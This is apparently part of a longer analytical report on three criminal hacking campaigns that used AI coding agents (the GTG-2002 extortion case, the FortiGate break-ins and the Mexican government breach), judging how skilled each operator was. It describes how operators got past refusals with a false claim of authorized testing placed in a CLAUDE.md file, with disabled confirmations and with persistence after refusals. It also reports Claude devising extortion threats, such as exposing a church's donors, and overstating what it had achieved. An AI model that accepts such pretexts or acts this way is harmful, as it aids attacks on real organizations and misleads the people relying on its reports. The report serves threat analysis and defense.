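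## The 2025 extortion campaign run through Claude Code

Anthropic's best-known case of 2025 involved an operator it tracks as GTG-2002. Anthropic says this person used Claude Code to write malware, break into organizations, copy private data and write ransom notes. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The operator threatened to publish the copied data, rather than encrypting files as a ransomware gang would, and demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more.

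Most of the published evidence suggests that the operator was not a novice, and Anthropic never called them one. Commentators have nonetheless used the case as an example of AI giving people abilities they lacked.

Some of the basic facts are unclear. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months and that the number of victims who had paid was unknown. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the discovery to June, while The Hacker News (2025) places the operation in July. The length matters because 17 victims in a month is about one every two days, which one person would struggle to manage by hand, while 17 over three months would be less remarkable.

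Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the campaign appeared to come from an individual outside the United States. Field (2025) wrote of a "cybercrime ring" in *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, but Klein's comments in the same article describe what a single person can do with agents.

In a video about the August report (a transcript of the video is on Hugging Face), Anthropic's investigators explained how the operator picked victims. The operator looked for organizations with a certain type of VPN, which lets staff connect to an office network remotely, and chose ones whose passwords they might already have or thought they could guess. The industry didn't matter, which is why the list included a church.

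### What "vibe hacking" means

Anthropic presented the case as "vibe hacking," a term that has probably shaped how people imagine the operator. The term comes from "vibe coding," which Andrej Karpathy, an experienced programmer, coined in February 2025. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), people with no knowledge of programming can build software by vibe coding. By June 2025, LeadDev's *"Vibe hacking" signals seismic shift for engineering leaders* (2025) had called vibe hacking a "darker twin" of vibe coding.

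In its written report, Anthropic used "vibe hacking" to mean a coding agent carrying out operations on a victim's network. In the video, its investigators added that the person giving the prompts doesn't need to know how to write or run code. But an expert can work this way too. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, use the term specifically for semi-skilled and highly skilled people who speed up their work with AI. They also consider it misleading, because most of what the model does in such cases is fairly basic programming. Because these definitions differ so much, the label is not evidence of how skilled GTG-2002 was.

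### A pretext in the instruction file

The operator used an instruction file, CLAUDE.md, to give Claude the same background in every session, and set the goals for each day's work in requests during the session.

Anthropic's simulated version of the file opens with the operator's pretext of being an authorized security tester for companies with support contracts. The operator then asks Claude to communicate in Russian, remember the context, keep logs and use every technique available. Most of the remaining headings follow the usual order of an intrusion, from connecting to a network to finding accounts and collecting passwords. The file also has a seven-step checklist for new networks and a section on more advanced methods, and ends with a reminder to be stealthy and create few files.

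Organizations pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and a real tester could have a file with many of the same headings. That probably made the pretext more believable. A list of attack methods looks suspicious on its own, but the file also gave Claude an explanation for why a tester would need one.

Putting the false claim of authorization in the file also saved the operator from repeating it in later requests, because Claude Code read the file at the start of each session. One investigator said in the video that the operator "found the right prompt and put it in the right place" to get past Claude's training and the defenses behind it.

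The word "found" may suggest trial and error, but Anthropic doesn't say how many versions the operator tried or whether Claude refused any of them. The lack of refusals in the written report is weak evidence that there were none. The report also mentions none for the British ransomware seller, but the investigators said in the video that Claude had refused that person many times.

The file gave Claude a default method that it was free to abandon. Anthropic calls the file "simply a preferential guide." According to the investigators, the operator told Claude to use whatever knowledge it had and to keep trying until it succeeded.

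### What the operator asked for during a session

The evidence for the second layer is less direct. Anthropic published two simulated Claude Code summaries that list the operator's requests. These are Anthropic's reconstructions of Claude's account of the operator's messages, so they are two steps removed from the operator's own wording.

Nearly all the requests in the first summary are for outcomes. The operator supplied access details and asked Claude to get into a company, collect confidential records, find the most valuable systems, look through executives' computers and turn the access into money. Claude was then to move on to the next victim. According to a bracketed note, the operator had also turned off confirmations, so Claude presumably didn't stop to ask permission before each step.

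The second summary concerns a government financial institution and includes narrower requests, such as repairing attack tools and extracting databases of login details. The operator may have known what to look for inside a network, but Claude would probably use technical terms in a summary even if the operator had typed something vague, like asking for everyone's passwords, so the summaries are better evidence of what the operator wanted than of how much they knew.

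This summary also includes both the pretext and the real purpose, describing the main work as a security assessment and the ultimate goal as proving complete control for extortion. If the real sessions looked like this, they contained enough information to show that the claim of authorized testing was false, and Claude carried on anyway. Anthropic doesn't comment on the contradiction, which could also come from how it condensed the material.

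The summary lists several companies as abandoned targets. Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator or Claude gave up on them, or why. The operator persisted with the campaign more than with any one target, much like the intruder AWS described. The operator could drop a difficult company and try others because Claude had scanned thousands of VPN connections for possible ways in.

### Which decisions Claude made

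The operator decided to make money through extortion, chose the kind of VPN to look for, and supplied the pretext and the preferred methods. Anthropic says Claude then made tactical and strategic decisions, including how to get into networks, which data to copy and how to word the threats. Claude also worked out how much to demand by analyzing each victim's stolen financial records.

The church is the clearest example. Claude found records of its donors, and the operator asked it to analyze the stolen data and devise an extortion scheme. In the video, the investigators said Claude suggested threatening to reveal who had donated and how much, on the theory that the church would pay to protect its members. The operator didn't need to know anything about church finances or notice that the donor list was worth stealing.

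Claude also wrote what Anthropic calls "profit plans." The simulated plan lists four options, which are to extort the organization, sell the data, target individual donors, or combine these, and includes price estimates, a chance of success and a recommendation. The ransom notes included victims' financial figures and staff numbers, along with threats based on their industry's regulations, and set a deadline of 48 to 72 hours to pay before the penalties increased.

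Claude drafted the threats and proposed the amounts, but a plan with four options still left someone to choose among them. Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator usually accepted Claude's recommendation, changed the amounts or rewrote the threats. Anthropic's interpretation that Claude *decided* the amounts and threats would be more convincing with a record of what the operator did after reading the plans.

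Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's independence have shifted. In August, Klein told Field that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end." In November, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop directing operations" in the extortion campaign. Both can be true, since Claude could carry out every step while the operator steered, and the investigators had already said in August that the operator would "gently nudge" it. But Anthropic had a reason to stress human direction of the extortion campaign in November, when it was presenting a Chinese espionage campaign as an escalation. It estimated that humans did 10 to 20% of the work in the espionage campaign, but has given no such figure for GTG-2002.

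The November report also raises doubt about the extortion campaign's results. During the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. One of the simulated documents from the extortion case is a triumphant report by Claude on a hacked government institution, with a check mark beside each type of access gained. Anthropic doesn't say whether the operator verified such claims. Anthropic may have confirmed the 17 victims in other ways, but it was sensible to write "potentially affecting".

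### When the first attempt at evasion failed

The August report describes one clear case of iteration. Claude altered an existing networking tool so that antivirus software wouldn't recognize it, and also wrote a replacement from scratch. When the first attempts at evasion failed, Claude found other ways to hide the programs, and the operator had it disguise some of them as ordinary Microsoft software. Claude also added fallback methods.

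The operator's messages after the failure would be more useful here than the list of fixes. The operator may have diagnosed the problem and asked for a particular technique, or just complained that the program had been caught. They may also have typed nothing. Claude had standing instructions to try everything until it succeeded, and a coding agent can read an error and try again without being told to.

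Anthropic says that the operator "specifically" used Claude for the Microsoft disguise, which suggests at least one definite request. That request would take a little familiarity with how malware hides, but Claude might have proposed the idea first. The campaign continued after a failure, though the episode gives very little indication of whether the operator understood what had failed.

### Was the operator a novice?

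Several companies treated the August report as a single story about people doing things they couldn't do before. The security company Abnormal AI wrote that AI was letting lone actors carry out sophisticated attacks "previously beyond their capabilities." The title of *Vibe Hacking And No-Code Ransomware*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, combines the extortion case with that of the British ransomware seller.

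Anthropic is partly responsible for this. The report's summary says that people with few technical skills have used AI for complex operations. Its example is developing ransomware, which is what the British seller did, but a reader could easily apply the claim to the extortion campaign, the first and most dramatic case study. That case study encourages the same reading when it describes Claude's malware work as "lowering the technical barrier" to making attack tools and says that AI can provide "instant expertise." But Anthropic never says that this operator lacked the skill to make such tools. It also says that the attacks would have been "more difficult and time-consuming" for individuals to carry out manually, which would be true even for an expert.

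In its summary of the report, Anthropic calls the operator a "sophisticated cybercriminal." I give that less weight as evidence of skill than I normally would, because Anthropic used the word "sophisticated" loosely.

It also called the North Korean employment scheme "sophisticated", while saying that the workers couldn't write basic code. Klein's comments to Field are more informative. He said that a "sophisticated actor" could now do alone what might have taken a team, and gave this case as the example. He didn't call the extortionist unskilled, although in the same interview he described the North Korean workers as people who don't know how to write code.

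The instruction file is the best published evidence of the attacker's skill. Its headings follow professional practice, and some concern problems that arise in real intrusions, such as keeping a connection stable. If the attacker wrote the file unaided, they had almost certainly broken into networks before, legally or not.

However, Anthropic doesn't say who wrote the instruction file. Hughes and colleagues point out that most cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts, templates and other resources that circulate in underground communities, and an instruction file would be easy to pass around. The operator could also have asked Claude or another model to write it. The simulated version includes the locations of certain tools, which suggests somebody had adapted the file to a particular computer, but Claude could have done that.

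The file's history would help settle this. If the operator revised the checklist after a failed break-in and the revision fixed the problem, they probably understood the checklist. If the file was complete on the first day and never changed, the operator is more likely to have copied it. Anthropic may have this history, but it published only one simulated version of the file.

The long list of victims doesn't necessarily mean the operator was skilled. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) separates what people know how to do from what they can get done with tools. "Script kiddies," for instance, attacked computers with programs written by others that they didn't understand. AI agents widen that gap. Some victims may also have been easy targets. The investigators thought the church probably had no automated defenses. The others included a defense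 contractor and a financial institution, but Anthropic doesn't say how well protected they were.

Research on other criminals makes it somewhat less likely that the person behind the campaign was a novice. Hughes and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and found that low-skill criminals got little out of vibe coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. The people who benefited were mostly skilled already. However, someone who is the lead case in a threat report could well be an exception to this pattern.

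The operator probably had some experience of breaking into networks, but it is less clear whether they could program. Claude wrote the disguised malware and repaired the tools, and nothing Anthropic published shows that the operator could have done either. Still, the evidence of low skill is weak, even weaker than for the ransomware seller, whom Anthropic judged unable to do the work alone. The case is better evidence that an AI agent lets one person do the work of several than that it lets an amateur do the work of an expert.

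### What Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared technical details with the authorities and other partners. It also began developing a classifier for this type of activity and added another detection method to its routine enforcement. Investigators had found the campaign by searching for misuse, so the new tools were presumably meant to detect similar campaigns without such a search.

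The espionage group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 used a similar pretext, persuading Claude Code to take part by claiming to work for legitimate security companies. Anthropic says the sustained nature of the attack eventually exposed it. The group had far more resources than one extortionist and split the work into tasks that looked harmless individually, so its success doesn't prove that the August changes would have failed against GTG-2002. But a false claim of authorized testing could still get an attack started.

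Refusing all such work would be a poor solution because real testers make many of the same requests. By June 2026, according to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic had added safeguards to its most capable models that block prohibited activity, such as mass data theft, as the request comes in. It was also directing riskier requests that could serve attack or defense through a Cyber Verification Program so that legitimate security workers could continue. If Anthropic verifies their identities, an operator should gain much less by claiming to be one of them in an instruction file. The real-time blocking covers only the most capable models, though, so someone using an older Claude model or another company's agent might never encounter it.

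## The FortiGate break-ins and what the operator did when plans failed

Anthropic published very little about what went wrong for the Claude Code extortionist. Much more is known about the failures in the case that Amazon's security team described in February 2026, because the operator kept notes and left them on an open server. Between January 11 and February 18, a Russian-speaking operator, or possibly a small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGates are firewalls made by Fortinet. They control what passes between an organization's network and the internet, and many also let staff connect from home.

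AWS rated the operator's skill as low to medium and suspected a financial motive. Cimpanu (2026), in *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices*, reported that most people discussing the case on social media also thought the operator wasn't particularly sophisticated.

### Weak passwords and a lot of automation

The operator scanned the internet for FortiGate devices whose administrator login page was reachable from the internet, then tried commonly reused passwords. This worked wherever the owner had chosen a weak password and required nothing else to log in. The operator didn't exploit any flaw in Fortinet's software. The campaign averaged about 15 devices a day, so the operator must have automated most of the work.

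Each device held a configuration file with recoverable passwords and a description of the network behind it. The operator used these to enter internal networks, then ran well-known free hacking tools. In several organizations they took over Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages staff accounts, and copied its whole database of login details. They also targeted backup servers. Ransomware gangs often do this first so that victims can't restore their files, but AWS doesn't report that the operator deployed ransomware.

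AWS says this scale would previously have required a larger and more skilled team. This claim is more convincing for the work inside the networks than for the break-ins, since criminals were guessing passwords in bulk long before chatbots existed. A much larger campaign against the same devices, FortiBleed, also relied on reused or leaked passwords and automated scripts. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* that it had reached more than 86,000 devices in 194 countries by October 2026. The FortiBleed hackers may have used AI too, but trying common passwords on thousands of login pages doesn't require it.

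### What the server could reveal about the prompts

AWS read the operator's files, which included AI-written attack plans, victims' configurations and the source code of the operator's tools. It had no access to the AI companies' logs, so most of what follows about the operator's requests is inferred from the operator's files.

A researcher who publishes as Cyber and Ramen analyzed what appears to be the same server. The Russian magazine Xakep put the number of files at 1,402 in *Злоумышленник взломал более 600 брандмауэров Fortinet с помощью ИИ* (2026). AWS had not named the AI services, but outside researchers identified them as Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek.

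CyberInsider reports that the second analysis also found two folders named after Claude, which held task results and cached prompts. If the operator wrote these prompts, they would be the best available evidence of how this operator wrote, but neither AWS nor CyberInsider quotes any of them.

That is uncertain, because the operator had a custom program, ARXON, that passed data from victims' networks to the models. Assured (2026) describes it as a layer between the raw data and the models, and says it used the models' answers to direct other tools. Someone needs to write a request for a program like this only once, and the program can then fill in each new victim's details and send the same request hundreds of times. AI may well have written that request too, since it wrote many of the operator's other tools.

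Someone other than the operator may have written some of the AI's instructions. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that one of the operator's servers had been running CyberStrikeAI, a free attack platform, which was last seen there on January 30. The platform's developer says it connects more than 100 security tools and comes with predefined roles and specialized skills for the AI. An operator who picks one of these roles is using text written by somebody else, who probably knows much more about hacking. Team Cymru's evidence shows that the platform was running on the server, but not what the operator did with it or how much of the campaign depended on it.

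Any estimate of this operator's prompting ability therefore has to allow for at least three possible authors: the operator, the platform's developer and the models.

### Asking for the whole plan

The operator's plans had step-by-step instructions, estimates of how long each step would take, expected success rates, and tasks in order of priority. AWS saw the plans and inferred that the operator had used AI to generate them.

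The operator probably asked for a complete plan, since a request for help with one command would rarely produce a document like that. It is less clear whether they also asked for the time estimates and success rates. Someone running a large campaign would have good reason to want them, because they help in deciding which victims are worth the time. But models often add such figures without being asked, and ARXON or the attack platform may have requested them by default.

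The success rates may also have misled the operator. A model given only a network scan has little basis for a precise estimate, and a novice lacks the experience to check it. AWS doesn't say how the estimates compared with the results, although an analyst could have compared them because the server apparently held both the plans and the notes on failures.

The plans cite academic research on AI agents that carry out attacks. AWS took this as a sign that the operator follows the literature, but the evidence is weak because AI wrote the plans and could have supplied the references.

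AWS describes only one request in any detail. The operator provided a map of a victim's network, with the machines' names and addresses, the services running on them, and working passwords. They asked for a step-by-step plan to reach systems they couldn't get into with the tools they had.

This is a rather good prompt. It has a clear goal, nearly all the relevant facts and a specified form for the answer, which makes it far more useful to a model than the simulated "please revise my code" from the North Korean workers. However, it took little expertise to write, because the operator's scanning tool had already collected most of the facts. The operator only had to hand over its output and say what they wanted. The request seems to lack any idea of the operator's own about how to proceed. An experienced intruder looking at the same map would probably have had a preferred route in mind and asked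 about that.

### Using a second model

According to AWS, the operator used one AI service as their main planner, toolmaker and assistant, and turned to a second for extra help planning how to move around inside a particular network. The Hacker News (2026) calls the second tool a "fallback."

If AWS is right, the operator asked another model when he or she got stuck. This doesn't require understanding why the first plan failed, and it can still work because the second model's answer may include something the first one's left out.

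The other accounts describe a different division of work. According to Cimpanu, the operator used DeepSeek for scripts that explored networks and extracted configurations, and Claude for assessing vulnerabilities and running attack tools. Assured says that ARXON sent network data to both models and got plans back. If ARXON routinely queried both, the operator wasn't always using the second model because the first had failed. All three descriptions could be accurate for different weeks or victims, but the published evidence doesn't show how often the operator switched models because they were stuck.

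It is also unknown whether refusals played any part. A person might turn to a second model because the first one declined to help, and the intruder in the Mexican government case also used two models. AWS mentions no refusals or pretext, but its files came from the operator's side and might not record a refusal unless somebody saved the conversation.

The operator also let Claude Code act without supervision. Claude Code's settings file approved several attack tools in advance, so the agent could run them without asking. Xakep says that it ran tools on its own in a number of cases. The settings contained login details for a victim's network, which suggests that somebody had prepared them for a particular break-in. Like the extortionist who turned off confirmations, this operator gave up the chance to check each step, though that was a small loss for someone who couldn't have judged the steps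 anyway.

### Where the plans failed

AWS found that the operator largely failed at anything beyond the most straightforward, automated attacks. According to the notes, attacks failed because the service had already been patched, a necessary network port was closed, or the victim's version of the operating system didn't have the flaw.

Some of these failures reveal more about the operator's skill than others. Experts also run into patched flaws and closed ports. Trying an attack on a system version it doesn't affect is stronger evidence of low skill, because a competent attacker would normally check the version first. But the AI's plan may have called for that attack, in which case the AI made the mistake and the operator failed to catch it.

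According to AWS, the operator could not repair a failed attack, adapt a plan, or think of another approach when the standard ones didn't work. They also could not compile custom exploits, which means turning an attack's source code into a program that runs against a given system. AWS attributed these failures to the operator because it considered the models' commands technically accurate.

AWS infers the operator's inability from the failures recorded in the files, and the inference is fairly well supported. But an operator who could have fixed an exploit and didn't think it worth the time would leave a similar record. AWS would have a stronger case if it had published an example of the operator trying to repair something and getting it wrong. It may have seen such attempts, since it confidently wrote "cannot" about someone it knew only from their files.

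The operator's tools also suggest low skill. AWS describes a program for exploring victims' networks, with versions in two programming languages. It worked for its purpose but failed in unusual situations. Its comments merely repeated function names, and more effort had gone into formatting the output than into what the program did. AWS thinks AI wrote it and nobody refined it much afterward. A good programmer in a hurry might also accept such code, but would be less likely to build a campaign of this size on it.

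According to AWS, the operator's own documentation included a final assessment that one victim's important systems were "well-protected" and had "no vulnerable exploitation vectors." AWS also lists operational reporting among the jobs that the operator gave to AI, so a model may have written those words. If so, the operator may have abandoned that victim based on an AI's assessment that there was no way in, and an unskilled operator could not have told whether the assessment was right.

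The evidence of low skill is moderately good, and better than for the ransomware seller or the extortionist. It doesn't rest only on how much the operator used AI. But the operator was not a complete beginner. AWS says they could run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks, and its skill rating includes the word "medium". They probably could have managed a small version of this campaign without AI, but not the custom tools or the work inside so many networks at once.

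The open server adds little to this evidence, because the people behind FortiBleed also exposed their server, and theirs was more than a hundred times as large a campaign as this one.

### Persisting with the campaign and giving up on targets

The campaign may have lasted longer than the five weeks AWS observed. Cimpanu reports that Cyber and Ramen traced it back to December, when the attacker was still experimenting. Over that period the operator acquired or built several tools and carried on through repeated failures.

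The operator was much less persistent with individual victims. AWS says that when a network was well defended, the operator "simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting." The request that came with the network map is a partial exception, because the operator had run out of options with their existing tools and asked for a new plan before leaving. AWS doesn't say how many attempts the operator typically made on a victim or how many hours they spent, so it is unclear whether they gave up after one failed plan or several.

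AWS interprets moving on as a sign that the operator's advantage came from efficiency and scale rather than deeper skill. It could also have been a sensible business decision. Cimpanu writes that many observers took the operator for an initial access broker, someone who breaks into companies and sells the access to other criminals, and he considers this a fair opinion on the available evidence. A broker has no reason to spend a week on one difficult company when the next ten may have weak passwords. The operator's interest in backup servers fits a broker less well, because backups usually matter more to whoever plans to deploy the ransomware.

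Skilled criminals also drop hard targets, so the habit alone doesn't identify a novice. But this operator moved on after failures that a more capable intruder could sometimes have fixed, which suggests a lack of skill.

The operator lost little by giving up on a target, because the list of possible victims was so long that even a low success rate would produce many. CyberInsider, citing the operator's logs, reports that one run of the scanning software processed 2,516 targets in 106 countries. That is about four times the 600 devices AWS counted, but the two figures probably measure different things. CyberInsider says the software worked through stolen configurations, which would imply that the operator had broken into far more than 600 devices, while Assured describes the roughly 2,500 only as "potential targets."

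Nobody has published how many networks the operator took over after entering them, which would be the most useful number for judging the operator. AWS says only "multiple organizations." Ten out of 600 would suggest the operator could do almost nothing once past the firewall, while 200 would make the "low" in AWS's rating hard to defend.

### Would a more capable agent have got further?

A better agent would probably remove some of these limits. Compiling a program and working out why it failed are ordinary jobs for a coding agent, and the operator may have struggled with them partly because of how they used the AI. Unlike a plan written in advance, an agent that runs the commands itself can see that a port is closed and try something else.

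An affiliate of The Gentlemen, a ransomware group, worked in this second way against the same type of device, according to Falcon Internet's summary of research by the security company Gambit Security. The affiliate gave Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, real error messages and responses from the firewall, and the agent adjusted its approach during the attack. The affiliate may have been more skilled than Amazon's operator, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person.

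The FortiGate operator may also have had this kind of feedback. Claude Code ran attack tools for them at least sometimes and would have received the error messages. AWS doesn't say whether the failures happened mainly when a person was following a written plan or also when the agent was in control. If the agent failed even when it was in control, the limit was the model's ability or the victim's defenses, and the operator's inability to debug mattered less than AWS suggests.

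In a September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI makes diverse networks "trivial to understand and adjust to," which is almost the opposite of what AWS had found in February. But that statement introduced cases involving what Anthropic called advanced threat actors. The report describes a Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt its malware each time a security product detected it, until none did. No person had to diagnose those failures, but the group had to think of the arrangement and set it up, and its members still stepped in to refine the agents' instructions.

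Other limits probably had more to do with the operator's judgment. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes another exposed server, whose owner used Claude Code and a second AI agent, OpenClaw, in a campaign that scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 successful attacks. That operator was equally indiscriminate about whom to attack, but became selective afterward, sorting through the access they had gained and checking the stolen data. The FortiGate operator's tools also ranked targets, but apparently by which services looked vulnerable, which identifies the easiest victims, who may not be the most valuable.

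An agent could help with this too. Claude worked out what the extortionist's victims could afford to pay, and it could presumably have told the FortiGate operator which of 600 organizations were worth more effort, or that the server holding all the evidence was open to the public. But the operator would have had to ask, and inexperienced people often don't know which questions to ask. A better model fixes that only if it offers such advice without being asked.

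A more capable agent would therefore probably have taken this operator deeper into some of the networks, but made less difference to what they did with the access. This can't yet be tested properly from the published cases. Anthropic says it found no malicious hacking on its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos, in the operations it investigated through August 2026, and it attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce the help an attacker can get from them. A low-skill operator might therefore not have been able to use the best available agent for these break-ins.

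## The Mexican government breach and its log of 1,088 prompts

AWS had to infer most of the FortiGate operator's requests from the resulting plans and tools. Investigators could read the requests directly in a campaign against Mexican government agencies that same winter. Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, recovered files from servers the attacker controlled, including a log of 1,088 prompts and the commands Claude Code ran in response.

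Gambit announced the breach on February 25, 2026 and published a technical report in April. According to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarizes that report, a single attacker broke into at least nine federal, state and local organizations between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The attacker stole 195 million taxpayer records from the federal tax authority alone. The attacker also built a service that looked up taxpayers in the authority's live systems, and used real data to forge tax certificates.

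Coding agents automatically leave a log of prompts on the computers they run on, according to Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco. The security company Trend Micro also found one of the attacker's servers exposed and read the conversations on it. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* uses technical details to confirm that this was the same attacker, so at least two teams have read some of the attacker's messages.

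### What the operator asked for

The operator wrote the prompts in Spanish. They asked Claude to find weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and automate the theft of data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude AI to steal Mexican government data* (2026).

The operator prepared some of the prompts in advance. SOCRadar dates this preparation to November 2025, when the operator also set up a project and listed patterns of commands that the agent was approved to run. The operator could have written those prompts slowly and carefully, copied them from somebody, or had a model write them, so the messages Claude received weren't always ones a person made up at the keyboard.

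In a session on December 27, the operator also supplied a 1,084-line reference document. (The similarity to the number of prompts is a coincidence.) Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions* calls it a hacking manual, and SOCRadar calls it a penetration-testing cheat sheet. It covered both breaking in and hiding one's traces. The operator had it saved for use in later sessions, much as the extortionist did with an instruction file. It is unclear who wrote either file.

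Much of the rest seems to have concerned specific tasks. Trend Micro's list includes reading a server's logs and settings, writing a script to scan an internal network, checking which security software was running, and finding the database tables that held login details. These tasks are narrower than most of the extortionist's requests in Anthropic's simulated summaries. But Trend Micro describes the tasks without quoting the messages, and one broad message could have led the agent to do several of them.

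The operator also asked for explanations of unfamiliar systems and used the answers to keep going, according to SOCRadar. For some problems they went to ChatGPT instead. Noroeste's *Reportan robo de datos del SAT e INE por hacker* says they asked it how to move through a network, which passwords they needed for certain systems, and how likely they were to be caught.

On the operator's instructions, Claude also recorded its work and findings in a separate folder for each victim. A later session could read the folder and pick up an unfinished task, so the operator's next message could be very short.

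### About five commands per prompt

The 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands over 34 sessions, or about 4.9 commands per prompt. The average session had 32 prompts and about 156 commands. If the log covers the whole campaign, the operator started about five sessions a week.

These averages, including 32 messages per session, suggest that the operator steered the agent fairly closely. Trend Micro read the conversations and likewise reports that the operator used the agent mainly as an assistant, watched what it did, and interrupted to correct it when it went in the wrong direction. By contrast, *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operator who left agents to attack hundreds of shops almost entirely unattended.

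However, very different ways of working could produce the same averages. If 1,000 of the prompts had led to one command each and the other 88 to about 49 each, the average would still be 4.9. The operator would then appear to supervise closely in nearly every message, even though about four fifths of the commands ran under a small number of broad instructions. A tester who wanted to imitate this operator would need to know how the commands were distributed across prompts, but SOCRadar and Hackread give only the totals.

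Messages that Claude refused would normally lead to no commands, as would many requests for an explanation. Both lower the average, so the agent probably ran more than five commands per message when it was attacking something. The average also gives a one-word message the same weight as a page of instructions.

Commands vary even more, from listing the files in a folder to starting a script that scans a whole network. Gambit's log of the first break-in at the tax authority shows Claude editing a script eight times in seven minutes. A person could hardly have read the results and typed a considered reply between edits, so Claude was probably revising the script mostly by itself during those minutes.

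The log also leaves out a large part of what AI did in this campaign. A custom program collected data from 305 of the tax authority's servers and sent it to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which produced 2,597 reports on what the servers were for and how to attack them. The operator presumably typed none of those requests individually. The count of 1,088 measures how often a person wrote to Claude Code during live break-ins, not how much work each hour of the operator's time produced.

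More than one person may have written the 1,088 prompts. Gambit attributes the campaign to a single operator, but Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* refers to "attackers," and Trend Micro also uses the plural at times. If two people took turns, one could have given broad orders while the other corrected details, and the averages would not describe how either of them wrote prompts.

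### What the operator did after a refusal

The operator presented the work as authorized security testing, a pretext that appears in several other cases. According to a transcript Gambit supplied to journalists, Claude objected that legitimate testers have no need to hide their actions and should document them. The operator kept going even after Claude refused some requests.

The published accounts disagree somewhat about how often Claude refused. A representative of Anthropic told the Los Angeles Times that the operator had probed Claude continuously until they got past its safeguards, and that Claude still refused occasionally once the campaign was underway. Trend Micro says that refusals were frequent, at least for some kinds of request. Neither gives a number. Over 1,088 prompts, a refusal rate of one in 50 would mean about 22 refusals, while a rate of one in five would mean about 218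 and require much more determination from the operator.

Despite this gap, the case is far better evidence of persistence than the others so far, because investigators could see a refusal and what the same person did next against the same target. About 40 minutes after Claude first refused, the operator was running commands on a live government server. That time included writing and repairing the attack, so the first refusal delayed the operator by less than 40 minutes.

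Later refusals may have hindered the operator more. Portnox, which sells network access controls, says in its reading of Gambit's report that the operator spent significant effort dealing with them and abandoned some approaches entirely. So the operator gave up some methods but continued with the project and often with the same target. A test that counts a refusal as a success if the user drops that request would count some of these refusals as successes, even though the operator still took the tax authority's data.

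Technical failures did not quickly deter the operator either. At Monterrey's water utility, they tried several ways to get further into the network, but better-maintained systems stopped them. Trend Micro also saw break-ins stall because the agent could not find a way to reach other machines. The FortiGate operator, by contrast, tended to leave such targets for easier ones. The difference may have more to do with their goals than their character, since someone who wants Mexico's taxpayer records can't get them from a badly protected company in another country.

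### Who wrote the 17,550-line program

Several things suggest that the operator had limited skill. Claude Code generated about 75% of the remote commands, and the operator needed explanations of unfamiliar systems and left the evidence where strangers could find it. Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a later campaign against Mexican ministries and took a similar exposure as a sign of "a fundamental lack of operational maturity."

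None of this is strong evidence of low skill. Skilled people in other cases also relied heavily on AI or left servers exposed. Experts also ask about systems they haven't seen before, and a state government's network probably has many of them.

The tools used in the breach, however, are impressive. Gambit's report, as quoted by Hackread, lists more than 400 attack scripts, including 20 that each targeted a different known software flaw. Hackread also describes a custom program of 17,550 lines that sent the stolen server data to OpenAI. If the operator had written that program, it would prove that they were skilled.

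The attackers almost certainly didn't write the program themselves. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, helped Gambit investigate the attack on the water utility and examined more than 350 files. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a 17,000-line program with the same name and reports that Claude wrote all of it and chose the name. The small difference in length could be due to rounding or a different version. Claude assembled the program from publicly known techniques, then kept adding features and fixing faults during the campaign. The program's length is therefore evidence of what Claude could do, and may also be a sign that nobody tried to keep the code tidy.

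If the two descriptions refer to the same program, Claude probably also wrote the instructions that GPT-4.1 received. In that case, a researcher who collected those instructions as examples of a criminal's prompts would be studying prompts that one model wrote for another.

The tailored scripts are also weak evidence that the operator was skilled. According to Trend Micro, a scanner identified weaknesses and the agent then wrote scripts to exploit them. The operator had to choose a scanner and give the agent its results, which someone could learn to do in an afternoon.

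The operator's corrections are better evidence of skill. Someone who can't follow what an agent is doing has trouble telling when it has gone wrong, and this operator interrupted Claude when it went wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on what they objected to. Stopping Claude for moving to the wrong server requires only knowing which server is the right one, while stopping it because a command would set off an alarm requires experience. Trend Micro doesn't say which kind of correction was more common. The preparation in November also suggests experience, because the operator knew before the first break-in that they would need approved commands and a way to organize the work.

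Portnox and SOCRadar drew different conclusions from the same Gambit report. Portnox wrote that AI "made a skilled attacker faster" and did not enable anything previously impossible, while SOCRadar wrote that AI had filled gaps in the attacker's knowledge. Neither company had information about the attacker's background, and both could be right if the attacker knew networks well but did not understand some of what they found there.

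The water utility is a clear example of such ignorance. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server connected to operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps. Dragos says the operator had not set out to attack such equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. Claude identified the server, rated it as valuable, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a long list of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the operator reached the equipment.

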